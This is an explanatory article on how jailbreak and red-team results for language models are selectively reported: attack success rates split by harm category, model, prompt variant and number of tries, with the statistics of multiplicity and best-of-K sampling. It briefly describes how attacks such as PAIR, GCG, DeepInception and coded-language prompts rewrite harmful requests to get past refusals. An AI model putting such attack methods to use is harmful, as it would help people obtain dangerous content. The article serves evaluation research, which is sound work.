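# Selective Reporting by Harm Category, Model and Prompt Variant in Red-Team Results

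## What is an attack success rate, and how is it split?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. With AI, it usually means sending a language model harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud, and looking for jailbreaks, which are wordings that get past the model's refusals. Red teams used to report mainly examples of bad behaviour. Companies, universities and testing bodies now also want numbers, usually the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which a human or automated judge decides that an attack obtained the harmful answer.

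One run yields many attack success rates, because the tester can calculate one for each type of harm, each model and each version of the attack, but a summary has room for only a few. Selective reporting means choosing which rates to show based on how they came out. It can mislead even when every printed figure is correct and nobody meant to deceive. The same problem arises in clinical trials when a report singles out the patients in whom a drug seemed to work, and medicine has developed rules for handling it.

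### One run, step by step

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a large recent run for MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The team began with 264 base prompts, which are harmful requests in plain form, before any attack changes them. There were 24 prompts for each of 11 harm categories, or types of harm, including violent crimes, hate, privacy and self-harm. To select them, the team sent about 12,000 candidate prompts to 12 models, kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two models, and ranked the remaining prompts by how many models had answered safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 from the top 75 in each category.

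The attacks, all taken from existing work, then rewrite the base prompt. An attack may wrap the request in a role-play, encode it, or ask for the answer in a fixed data format. The results cover 11 attacks on eight target models, meaning the AI models under attack. Each rewritten prompt was sent as a single message with no follow-up.

A judge then decided whether each answer counted as a successful attack. The judge can be a person or a program. Here it was a set of language models applying a written standard, which scores from 0 to 2 how far an answer treats the harm as acceptable and, separately, how far it helps someone to commit it. In most categories a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. (Automated judges make errors, and not always evenly across models and attacks.) Two rates follow:

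- attack success rate = violating answers to attacked prompts ÷ all judged answers to attacked prompts
- baseline rate = violating answers to base prompts ÷ all judged answers to base prompts

The baseline rate matters because models answer some harmful requests without an attack. Over the whole run, the baseline rate was 11.08% and the attack success rate was 18.65%, so the attacks added 7.57 percentage points.

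### The results as a grid

MLCommons presents such results as a matrix, with harm categories as rows, types of attack as columns and a verdict in each cell. The complete data have more dimensions, because each verdict belongs to one base prompt, one target model and one prompt variant, meaning one version or setting of an attack among several the tester could have run. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) points out that most jailbreaks come as families of variants. PAIR, for instance, uses a second language model to revise the prompt repeatedly, and the tester must choose among three templates and decide how many rounds of revision to allow. Repeated samples add another dimension, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal in one sample and instructions in another.

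*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment. Three small open models were given 50 harmful requests, in plain form and under eight attacks, and three judges scored the responses, which makes 81 rates. The 27 rates below come from one judge, a language model that checks for refusal and scores how specific and convincing the answer is.

| Attack | What it does to the base prompt | Answers drawn per request, at most | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
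|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | Nothing | 1 | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Low-resource languages | Translates it into Zulu, Hmong and two others | 4 | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| DeepInception | Sets it inside a layered science-fiction story | 1 | 30% | 32% | 50% |
| In-context attack | Puts 20 harmful questions and answers before it | 1 | 0% | 44% | 2% |
| Persuasive prompts | Recasts it with five persuasion techniques | 5 | 22% | 100% | 36% |
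| PAIR | Has a second model revise it repeatedly | 9 | 8% | 34% | 20% |
| GCG | Adds a computed string of characters | 1 | 18% | 34% | 28% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves a wording by genetic search | 1 | 0% | 64% | 46% |
| Rewriting | Has the target model rephrase it repeatedly | 25 | 0% | 64% | 4% |

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the baseline rate, which is the share of requests the model answers without the attack. DeepInception's success rates on Llama 2 and Vicuna are almost the same, at 30% and 32%. But without the attack, Llama 2 answered none of the requests and Vicuna answered 24%, so the attack added 30 percentage points on Llama 2 and 8 on Vicuna.

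The third column is just as important. MLCommons counts answers, whereas Nguyen and colleagues count requests, and a request is a success for this judge if any of its answers passes. More answers mean more chances. If every try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, that comes to about 60% after 90 tries, though the attack has not improved in the slightest. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the formula is only a guide, but the effect is easy to produce. When the team sent Llama 2 the same 50 plain requests 100 times each, the judge counted half of the requests as successes. The table has 0% for that model and those requests, from one try each. (An informal reading by hand put the figure nearer 42% than 50%.)

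### Estimate and estimand

Which of those two baseline rates is right depends on what the tester wants to know. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the estimand, which is the quantity in the world that a reported rate is supposed to estimate, from the estimate, which is the number produced by one particular run. To define the estimand, a tester has to state what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the base prompts represent, and what the attacker can do, including how many tries are allowed.

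They illustrate this with an imagined medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on standard care. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is making a claim about future patients. The trial supports that claim only if its patients resemble future ones and the gap is too large to be explained by chance. The doctor is also assuming that three-year survival is the right thing to compare, leaving aside side effects and cost. The same questions apply when a new jailbreak has a success rate of 65% and an old one has 40%.

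Attack success rates are not comparable when one attack gets more tries than another, just as a trial cannot compare two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients it has. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a 2023 jailbreak study, which reported 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG, the attack that adds a computed string. The study counted the best-scoring of 392 answers to each request for its own method, but only a single answer for GCG. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. The team also took another study's prompts, unaltered, and generated 50 answers to each at a high setting for randomness. This gave a success rate of 83% on a version of Llama 2, close to the 88% that the other study had reported for its best jailbreak with about as many tries. The judges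 were not identical, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, much of a jailbreak's apparent success may come from repeated tries.

Splitting the data creates more quantities to estimate. A rate for fraud is meant to describe fraud requests in general, but the tester has only a couple of dozen, chosen by hand. Maple and colleagues warn that the MLCommons prompts are not a random sample of each category, which no calculation on the results can fix.

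### Five out of ten, fifty out of a hundred

A calculation can show how much luck might matter. If an attack succeeds on 5 of 10 fraud prompts in one run and 50 of 100 in a bigger one, both rates are 50%. But a 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 19% to 81% for the small run and from 40% to 60% for the large one. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method, the exact binomial interval, and reports 41.7% to 58.3% for 75 successes in 150 prompts. Commonly used prompt sets hold only 100 to 500 prompts before they are divided by category.

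*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that the 95% means that, over a long series of valid studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. It is not the probability that this particular interval does. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual textbook approximation gives intervals that are too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred items. If a category has 24 prompts and none succeeds on some model, the approximation gives an interval of zero width, as if the model were certainly safe, while the exact method gives an upper limit of about 14%.

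A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis under test, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were true. Suppose the attack is known to work on 30% of harmful requests overall, and the tester suspects that it works more often on fraud. The hypothesis under test is that the true rate for fraud is also 30%. If it were, five or more successes in ten prompts would occur in 15% of runs, a p-value of 0.15. Fifty or more in a hundred would occur in about two runs in 100,000, a p-value of 0.00002. By convention, many researchers call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is 0.05 or below. Six successes in ten prompts would meet that threshold, because a category with a true rate of 30% produces six or more in 4.7% of runs. In each of those runs, the tester would report a weakness that does not exist. This is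 a false positive of the test, which is different from a judge's false positive, a harmless answer marked as harmful.

For Greenland and colleagues, "every other assumption" includes the assumption that nobody used the results to decide which analyses to present. If the tester looked through 11 categories, saw that fraud had the highest rate and then computed a p-value for fraud alone, the 0.05 threshold no longer corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate. Readers are poorly equipped to notice this. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found widespread misreading of these measures even among people with advanced statistical training.

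### Who gains from which number

Researchers who publish an attack benefit from reporting a high success rate. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that an attack can earn publication by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to hold up across many models and attackers. Attack claims, Zhang writes, "need only be existential". One favourable case is enough to show that a vulnerability exists, but it is a problem when the rate from that case is presented as the attack's general success rate. Beyer and colleagues observe that most papers report the setting that maximises the success rate for the resources available. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote that substantial exaggeration by jailbreak developers was "perhaps more common than not".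 They blamed the lack of a good shared benchmark, which left researchers to build their own, and did not allege bad faith.

People with no attack of their own to promote also pick the strongest setting. The MLCommons team tried different configurations of each attack on about 15 prompts, separate from those used for the final figures, and kept the configurations with the highest success rates. This is sensible for a stress test, and using separate prompts keeps the choice from directly inflating the final figures, but the published rates are still for attacks near their best.

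A model's developer benefits from a low attack success rate and has wide freedom over what to publish. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public repository. They found that safety coverage depended on the developer and hardly at all on the model's popularity. A quarter of the models had no safety-specific fields, and the existing safety sections often included a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" but no account of how anyone had tested it. These omissions do not show that developers ran tests and held back the bad results.

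Still, the table above shows how much authors can choose what to report. An author promoting persuasive prompts could truthfully report 100% success on Vicuna, and the developer of Qwen3 could truthfully report that none of 50 harmful requests succeeded in plain form.

Reporting only the overall average would remove that freedom, but it would also hide differences between categories. In the MLCommons run, the average rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. The rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons, but fell slightly for sexual content, from 20.31% to 17.67%. Anyone deciding whether to release a model would want to see the weapons figure separately. Some of the split figures rest on very few answers, however. The 1.56% for violent crimes is three answers out of 192, so "a rise of 15 points" is a more reliable description than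 "a tenfold rise", because one or two more such answers would change the ratio substantially.

Differences between models can be larger still. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical test conditions, the highest estimate was more than a hundred times the lowest. A customer choosing one of these models would learn almost nothing about it from the average of the four.

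## How many headline numbers can one red-team run produce?

A summary of the MLCommons run can report one of the 11 attacks or pool them all, and the same goes for the 11 harm categories and the eight target models. That allows up to 12 × 12 × 9 = 1,296 different attack success rates from one run, and a writer could truthfully report a modest effect, a severe one or none, depending on the rate chosen. The average rise was 7.57 percentage points, but Maple and colleagues report a rise of about 21 points on the three smaller models, while three of the five larger models gave fewer harmful answers under attack than without it.

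Even a grand average depends on what counts as an attack. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, with the judge used for the table above, the average over all attacks and models is 26.8%. Including the plain requests as a ninth attack lowers it to 24.7%.

A team that chooses its headline number from so many rates may pick one that is high only by luck and would fall if the team ran the test again. It may also pick one that is accurate but describes an unusual setting, a large number of tries or a weak target model.

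### Ten categories with no real difference

Suppose an attack succeeds on half of all harmful requests, whatever the type of harm, and a tester tries it on ten prompts in each of ten categories. Eight or more successes in a category are then as likely as eight or more heads in ten coin tosses. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of tosses, 45 have eight heads, 10 have nine and 1 has ten, so the chance is 56/1,024, or 5.5%. Each category therefore has a 94.5% chance of staying below 80%, and the chance that all ten do is 0.945^10, or 57%. In the other 43% of runs, at least one category shows a success rate of 80% or more, even though the attack works equally well in all ten.

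With eight models of this kind, the tester has 80 rates to look at:

| What the tester looks at | Chance that some rate is 80% or more | Highest rate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One category, named in advance | 5.5% | 50% |
| Ten categories on one model | 43% | 74% |
| Ten categories on each of eight models | 99% | 86% |

The middle column shows multiplicity, the growth in false findings as comparisons multiply. If each of m independent tests has a chance α of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − α)^m. This is the formula for repeated tries at a jailbreak, with categories in place of tries. At the usual 0.05 threshold it gives 40% for ten tests and 98% for eighty. (Statisticians have several corrections for this, which a later section compares.)

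The last column shows the winner's curse: a result picked because it is the largest tends to overstate the true value. The highest of the ten categories averages 74% when the true rate is 50%. If the tester wrote ten new prompts for that category and ran the attack again, the expected rate would be 50%. The overstatement is smaller when each category has more prompts. With 100 prompts in each, the highest of ten categories averages about 58%, and a rate of 80% practically never occurs.

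Luck can also hide a real weakness. Suppose the true rate is 60% for fraud and 50% for each of the other nine categories. With ten prompts per category, fraud has the highest measured rate in only about 16% of runs and ties for the highest in another 18% or so, so a report that names only the category with the highest measured rate would usually name the wrong one.

This can happen even when an analyst runs only one test and discards nothing. Suppose she reads down the table, notices fraud at 80%, thinks of a good reason why fraud should be a weak spot, and tests only that category. If privacy had reached 80% by chance instead, she would have noticed privacy and found a reason for that. Her chance of finding a category at 80% or more is therefore still 43%. It rises to 69% if an unusually safe category (20% or less) would also have caught her eye. If she had written down "fraud, 80% or more"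 before looking, the chance would have been 5.5%.

These figures assume that every prompt is an independent draw. Real prompts and models show clustering, meaning that observations with a common source tend to agree. If the ten fraud prompts are rewordings of one request, they succeed or fail together, and extreme category rates become more common. If each category's ten prompts were exact copies, every category rate would be either 0% or 100%. Clustering across models has the opposite effect, because models that all fail on the same prompts produce fewer than 80 independent rates. With eight identical models, the chance of at least one rate of 80% or more falls from 99% to 43%. The average number of such rates is still 4.4 out of 80, but a category that reaches 80% on one model then does so on all eight.

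The same calculation applies to the MLCommons benchmark, which used 24 prompts in each of 11 categories on eight models. If the true rate were 50% for every combination of category and model, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the 88 combinations would show 75% or more. Maple and colleagues did not publish these 88 rates. They adopted a rule that results this sensitive should appear only with margins of error, and concluded that they could not yet calculate adequate ones. The sample of prompts was small, and the automated judge made more errors than their target allowed. The judge also returned only yes-or-no verdicts, so any margin would have reflected sampling error but not the judge's uncertainty.

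### One attack, many settings

Luck matters less when a tester compares settings of a single attack, because their success rates can differ enormously. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, by Maple and colleagues, measures these differences for two attacks on small open models. The team used 100 prompts from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and kept its mix of seven harm categories. They tried nine settings of PAIR, the attack in which a second model revises the prompt. They also tried 36 settings of an attack that teaches the target model an invented code and then makes the request in that code. The same judge model scored every answer.

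They propose two measures to go with the best rate:

- Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best rate − mean rate) ÷ best rate
- Union Coverage = prompts on which at least one setting succeeded ÷ all prompts

The Variant Sensitivity Measure is 0 if every setting does equally well and approaches 1 if only one setting out of many works.

| Attack | Target model | Settings | Best rate | Mean rate | Variant Sensitivity Measure | Union Coverage |
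|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision by a second model | Mistral 7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| Revision by a second model | Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Invented code | Mistral 7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Invented code | Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Invented code | Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

With the invented code on Mistral, the best of the 36 settings succeeded on 81% of prompts and the mean was 15.94%, so the Variant Sensitivity Measure is (81 − 15.94) ÷ 81 = 0.803. A paper that reported only the 81% would overstate the average setting's success by a factor of five. The median was lower still, at 2%, and 15 of the settings never succeeded. The 81% also understates what an attacker could achieve by trying every setting, because each of the 100 prompts drew a harmful answer under at least one of them.

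The winner's curse explains little of this, since chance alone would not produce a difference as large as 0 versus 81 successes in 100. The best rate is a fair estimate of how one unusual setting affects one model, but a poor guide to its effect on others. The setting that scored 81% on Mistral scored 37% on Qwen3 and 1% on Llama 3.1.

The Variant Sensitivity Measure depends heavily on which settings the tester includes. On Mistral, six of the 36 settings succeeded far more often than the others, at rates from 49% to 81%. If the team had tested only those six, the best rate would still be 81%, but the mean would be 66% and the measure would drop from 0.80 to 0.19. An author can get a reassuringly low value by leaving out the settings that fail. Averaging over settings also weights them equally, although no attacker chooses settings at random. The paper therefore recommends that authors list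 the settings they tried and state the weights behind the mean.

Union Coverage can rise because different settings are suited to different prompts, or only because each extra setting is another try. Maple and colleagues conclude from it that different settings break different prompts, but their results don't rule out the second explanation. With the most revision rounds on Mistral, the three versions of the revision attack succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of prompts, and at least one succeeded on 88%. If each version had succeeded on an independent random selection of prompts, together they would have covered 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31 = 93%, slightly more than they did. The gap between 69% and 88% is therefore no evidence that the versions are suited to different prompts. To test for that, the team would have to run the best version three times and see how much of the gap remained, and the paper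 has no such comparison. The distinction matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the variants differ, though a defender may not care, since the prompts are exposed either way.

The paper argues that red-team reports should keep the best success rate but not report it alone. A real attacker would use the best setting, which some see as a reason to report only that rate, but a single high rate could come from an attack that works under most settings or from one that works only after a long search, and these are different threats. The paper also disputes that careful readers can already find this information. Papers that compare settings rarely publish which prompts each setting broke, so readers cannot calculate how many prompts were broken by at least one setting. The paper cites an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks. Its developers reported that changing the programming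 language raised the success rate on Claude 2 from 24% to 74%, which is more than most papers disclose, but their abstract gives only a best case.

The evidence covers two attacks and three small open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. The team left out leading commercial models because running every setting on them would have been too expensive.

### Any try, one try or every try

The number of tries affects the rate as much as the setting does. In the earlier comparison, the best-of-392 rate was 89% and the one-try rate was 31%. The 392 answers to each request came from 49 configurations of the target model, with eight answers from each.

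The original study concluded that some configurations made models more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers to each of 100 plain requests under every configuration. The one-try rate stayed near 20% in nearly every configuration, except those with the most random answers, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily as the answers became more random.

A one-try rate cannot be converted into a best-of-K rate without knowing how the chances of success vary between requests. For example, two models could both have a one-try rate of 20%. If the first always answers the same 20 of 100 requests and never answers the other 80, its rate after 49 tries is still 20%. If the second has a one-in-five chance of answering any request on each try, its rate after 49 tries is 1 − 0.8^49, which is over 99.99%. Greater randomness moved the real models some way from the first pattern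 towards the second. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, but a larger number went from practically no chance to a small one, and small chances add up over 49 tries. To compare the two attacks more fairly, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring the rival attack on its best of 392 as well, using the 500 candidate prompts it generates along the way.

The number of tries can also change which attack ranks first. In the table above, the rewriting attack scores 64% on Vicuna with up to 25 answers per request, and the layered-story attack scores 32% with one. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five answers per request, rewriting fell to 16% and the story attack rose to 66%. The limit also left rewriting with one starting point instead of five, so the number of answers may not account for the whole reversal. For the story attack, five independent tries at 32%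 would have given 85%, not 66%, if all requests were equally hard.

More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong, as Beyer and colleagues point out. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, an attack that never produces a harmful answer would appear to succeed on 98% of requests after 392 tries at each.

A tester can also lower the rate by counting a prompt as a success only if it works every time. A prompt that works with probability p on each try works on all k tries with probability p^k. At p = 80%, at least one of ten tries succeeds almost always, but all ten succeed only 11% of the time. The same attack could therefore have a headline success rate of 100%, 80% or 11%.

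Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, tested four attacks on five open models and report that success falls by up to 30 percentage points when a jailbreak has to work on more than one attempt. In their detailed results, going from one evaluation to ten lowers the success rate by 12 to 24 points. The most successful attack drops from 96% to 80%, but the ranking of the attacks stays the same.

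The cause of the drop is less clear than it appears from that summary. The repeated evaluations mostly repeated the judging step, and the judge's verdicts varied at random. When the team fixed the judge so that it always gave the same verdict on the same answer, the drop disappeared, and they attribute all of it to the judge. Their experiment shows that borderline verdicts are unstable, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the jailbreaks themselves work reliably. Part of it also rests on only ten prompts, where one changed verdict moves the rate by ten percentage points.

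Which rule to use depends on what the rate is meant to estimate. The "any try" rate suits an attacker who can easily keep asking and will recognise a useful answer, while the "every try" rate suits someone who wants to pass on a prompt that others can rely on. Readers often cannot tell which rate a paper reports. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and omit its calculation from their published code.

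### Which prompts, and whose implementation

Researchers often test on part of a public prompt set to save money. Beyer and colleagues list evaluations that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and say that in many cases the researchers documented their selection "poorly or not at all".

Suppose an attack succeeds on exactly half of a set of 400 prompts. A random subset of 50 will usually show a success rate between 37% and 63%. If a tester draws five random subsets and reports only the highest rate, that rate will average about 58%. A tester who chooses prompts freely after seeing the results can get any rate from 0% to 100%. Readers can't tell which of these happened unless they know how the 50 prompts were chosen. There is no evidence that the researchers on that list chose prompts based on the results, and some subsets have a clear rationale. For example, the 50 requests that Nguyen and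 colleagues used come from earlier work that removed near-duplicates from a larger set.

Beyer and colleagues also give a reasonable defence of small prompt sets. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of model computations for a single prompt, so a rule requiring full sets would shut out poorly funded groups. If an attack's effect is large, 50 prompts are enough to reveal it. Careful selection can also help. One group found that 100 well-chosen questions reliably approximated models' scores on an ability test of more than 15,000 questions. But Beyer and colleagues argue that small subsets only shift the work to later researchers, because when every paper uses its own selection, anyone who wants a fair comparison has to run all the older attacks again.

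Even with the same prompts, the success rate can depend on how the tester codes the attack. Beyer and colleagues ran one well-known attack on Llama 3.1 8B in several versions that a competent researcher might plausibly have written. The versions differed in details such as how they formatted the conversation, which characters they allowed and how precisely the computer stored the model's numbers. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when the team left out the model's standing instructions (its system prompt). Some of the 14-point spread may be chance, given the usual size of these test sets. But if a new attack beats an old one by ten points, its lead could come from how the researchers coded the old one.

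*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks from their papers, and from the original code where it was available, then ran each one under conditions matched as closely as possible to its paper. The new success rates were on average 0.26 points higher than the published ones, and the typical difference in either direction was 5.7 points. The procedure slightly favoured agreement, because an attack that came out more than ten points too low got a second round of repairs and one that came out too high did not. Even so, the result suggests that most published rates are accurate for the conditions in which they were measured, though readers still need to ask how typical those conditions were.

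### Which models get attacked

One of those conditions is the target model. *Jailbreak Foundry* provides the best evidence on how attack papers choose it, although its data were collected for another purpose. It lists one target for each of the 30 attacks, generally the most recent OpenAI GPT model in the attack paper's main results. The target is GPT-4 (released in 2023) or GPT-4o (2024) for 28 of the attacks, including 16 of the 18 published in 2025. Because this selection favours GPT models, the list doesn't measure how often papers tested other companies' models. But it should not make the targets look older than they were, since it favours the newest GPT model in each paper's main results.

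Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge, which shows what the choice of target does to the rate:

| Target model | Mean success rate of the 30 attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9.1% |

The average attack success rate is two and a half times as high on GPT-4o as on GPT-5.1. Rates for individual attacks vary even more, from 0% to 94% on GPT-5.1, and one attack succeeds on every request to Qwen3 but on none to GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS completely resisted half of the attacks, but another succeeded 82% of the time. The paper warns that conclusions from any single model may not generalise.

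The table probably exaggerates how much safer the newer models are. Each attack ran with the settings from its own paper, and most of those papers targeted GPT-4 or GPT-4o. An attack adjusted until it works on GPT-4o will probably work less well on other models. The same attacks might succeed more often on GPT-5.1 with settings chosen for that model.

*JailMeter* (2026) reports a similar pattern from 11 attacks on 12 models of the Llama and GPT families. Attacks succeed less often on newer models, most clearly within a family. Size also affects the results, since small models sometimes resist an attack only because they fail to follow its complicated instructions. Recent models are not always hard to attack, however. In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (2025), a standard attack did badly against Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 but worked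 very well on Qwen 2.5, a model of about the same age.

The same paper says that most jailbreak studies concentrate on Llama 2 and Vicuna, both from 2023, but supports this with four examples rather than a count. Researchers still test small, older models. *Diagnose Before You Refine*, an attack paper from October 2026, uses two sets of 100 prompts and five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the newest from 2024.

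*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) provides a much larger count, for research on what models can do in fields such as medicine, law and education. It identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and could score the models in 12,668 of them on a general index of capability. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5. The gap has been growing by about four points a year. Its size is uncertain because most papers do not give their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. Among the 746 scorable papers that do give dates, the median gap was 3.52 points.

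That audit did not include attack papers. Medical studies that use an old model tend to understate what current AI can do, while attack studies that use one tend to overstate how well the attack works on current AI.

Gringras and Salahshoor do not know why researchers chose the models they did, and the reasons are no clearer in the attack literature. The published papers would look the same if researchers had tried their attacks on newer models and dropped the poor results. But there are also ordinary reasons to choose older or open models. Some attacks need access to a model's internal numbers, which only open models allow. Maple and colleagues cite the price of commercial models, and Monteuuis and colleagues avoided them because systematic jailbreaking would probably have broken the providers' terms of service. Using older models also makes it easier to compare a new attack with earlier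 ones tested on the same models.

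## Which harm categories get tested and reported?

Prompt writers have to decide which harms to include and how to group them before anyone picks a target model. There is no standard list, and five widely used benchmarks divide harm into anywhere from 7 to 314 categories.

JailbreakBench has ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, including fraud, privacy and disinformation. HarmBench, which supplied the prompts for the comparison of attack settings above, has seven, and SORRY-Bench has 44 narrower ones. AIR-Bench takes its categories from government regulations and company policies, and arranges them in four levels, from four broad groups to 314 specific risks. AILuminate, from MLCommons, has only 12 categories but far more prompts than the others. MLCommons keeps half of those prompts hidden so that developers cannot train on them.

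| Benchmark | Harm categories | Prompts | Prompts per category | Highest category rate by luck alone, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 10 | 100 | 10 | 74% |
| HarmBench | 7 | 400 | about 57 | 59% |
| SORRY-Bench | 44 | 440 | 10 | 83% |
| AIR-Bench | 314 | 5,694 | about 18 | 83% |
| AILuminate | 12 | 24,000 | about 2,000 | 52% |

The last column repeats the previous section's coin-toss calculation, assuming that all categories within a benchmark are the same size. By this calculation, someone who reported only the worst category would report about 83% on SORRY-Bench and about 52% on AILuminate for the same attack.

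The mix of prompts also determines how much each harm counts in the overall average. A quarter of HarmBench's requests are for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. A model that reproduced all of that text and refused everything else would have an attack success rate of 25% on HarmBench and 0% on JailbreakBench, which has no copyright category.

### Merging and splitting

*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports results for two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, V3.2 and a variant called V3.2-Speciale, on six categories of harm:

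| Harm category | Speciale, no attack | Speciale, attacked | V3.2, no attack | V3.2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 26.0% | 54.0% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Illegal activity | 10.0% | 47.6% | 0% | 7.2% |
| Misinformation | 4.0% | 36.8% | 0% | 9.2% |
| Physical or psychological harm | 2.0% | 53.2% | 0% | 14.4% |
| Hate | 14.0% | 42.4% | 0% | 11.2% |
| Sexual content and minors | 14.0% | 38.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
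| Average | 11.7% | 45.3% | 0.3% | 9.6% |

Under attack, the worst category for V3.2 is physical or psychological harm, at 14.4%. Another team might reasonably have merged those prompts with the ones on sexual content and minors, at 4.0%, under a heading such as "harm to individuals". The merged category would have a rate of 9.2%, the midpoint of the two, and privacy would become the worst category at 11.6%, even though the model's answers would be the same.

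Merging harm categories can lower the highest rate but never raise it, because a merged rate is an average of its parts. Splitting categories has the opposite effect. Broad categories therefore benefit a developer who wants a reassuring "worst category", while narrow ones benefit someone promoting an attack.

Which category looks worst also depends on the measure. On Speciale, privacy has the highest failure rate both with and without an attack. But the attacks added 51 percentage points for physical or psychological harm and 28 for privacy, so physical or psychological harm would look worst in a report on the effect of jailbreaks. On V3.2, sexual content and minors is the only category with any failures before the attack, but it has the lowest failure rate afterwards.

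### Ten prompts about politics

A category's name may also describe its prompts poorly. A large comparison of jailbreaks reported its highest success rate, over 80%, for a category called "Political Activities". A re-reading of the category's ten prompts found only one clear policy violation, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The high rate therefore may not show that models' defences are weakest on politics.

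If a set of ten equally weighted prompts contains one clear violation, seven borderline prompts and two harmless ones, the true success rate cannot exceed 80%, even if all seven borderline prompts count as violations. If none of the seven counts, the limit is 10%. Any reported rate above 80% must include some answers to harmless requests. A model could refuse the one clear violation, answer the other nine prompts and have an "attack success rate" of 90% without breaking any clear rule.

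Calling a prompt "borderline" is a judgement, and another reader might sort the seven differently. That is also a reason not to rank this category against one made up of malware requests. Models may have answered the political prompts more often because they were less objectionable.

A baseline rate for each category would help reveal this problem, since models tend to answer harmless questions without any attack. But a high baseline can also mean that a model is unsafe, so someone still has to read the prompts.

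A rule for judging answers can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the extreme example of defining an unsafe answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply that rule consistently, but the resulting rate would not measure safety.

Even experts can find it harder to write clearly harmful prompts in some categories than in others. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), experts reviewed a sample of prompts meant to be harmful whatever the user's stated intention. They agreed that the prompts on biology, cyber attacks, and radiological and nuclear weapons were realistic and clearly aimed at misuse, or suggested specific improvements. Their ratings of the chemistry and explosives prompts were more mixed, and some of those prompts may be closer to legitimate uses. A higher success rate for chemistry than for biology on such a set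 might reflect this difference between the prompts.

### What OpenAI reports by category

Developers usually publish their own safety results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes how the company tested it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is a fairly open example. It compares the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model on 13 categories of disallowed content, four categories of jailbreak prompts and six categories of image input. It gives a rate for every category, including the three that got worse.

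The two text tests give opposite impressions of some harms. In the content test, the October model's worst category was threatening harassment, where 29.4% of answers were unsafe. In the jailbreak test, OpenAI merged abuse, disinformation and hate into one category, which was the model's best, with 1.9% of answers unsafe. Merging alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because at least 14.7% of answers were unsafe in each of the content test's hate and harassment categories. OpenAI made the jailbreak prompts by inserting known attacks into examples from the content test, but does not say which examples.

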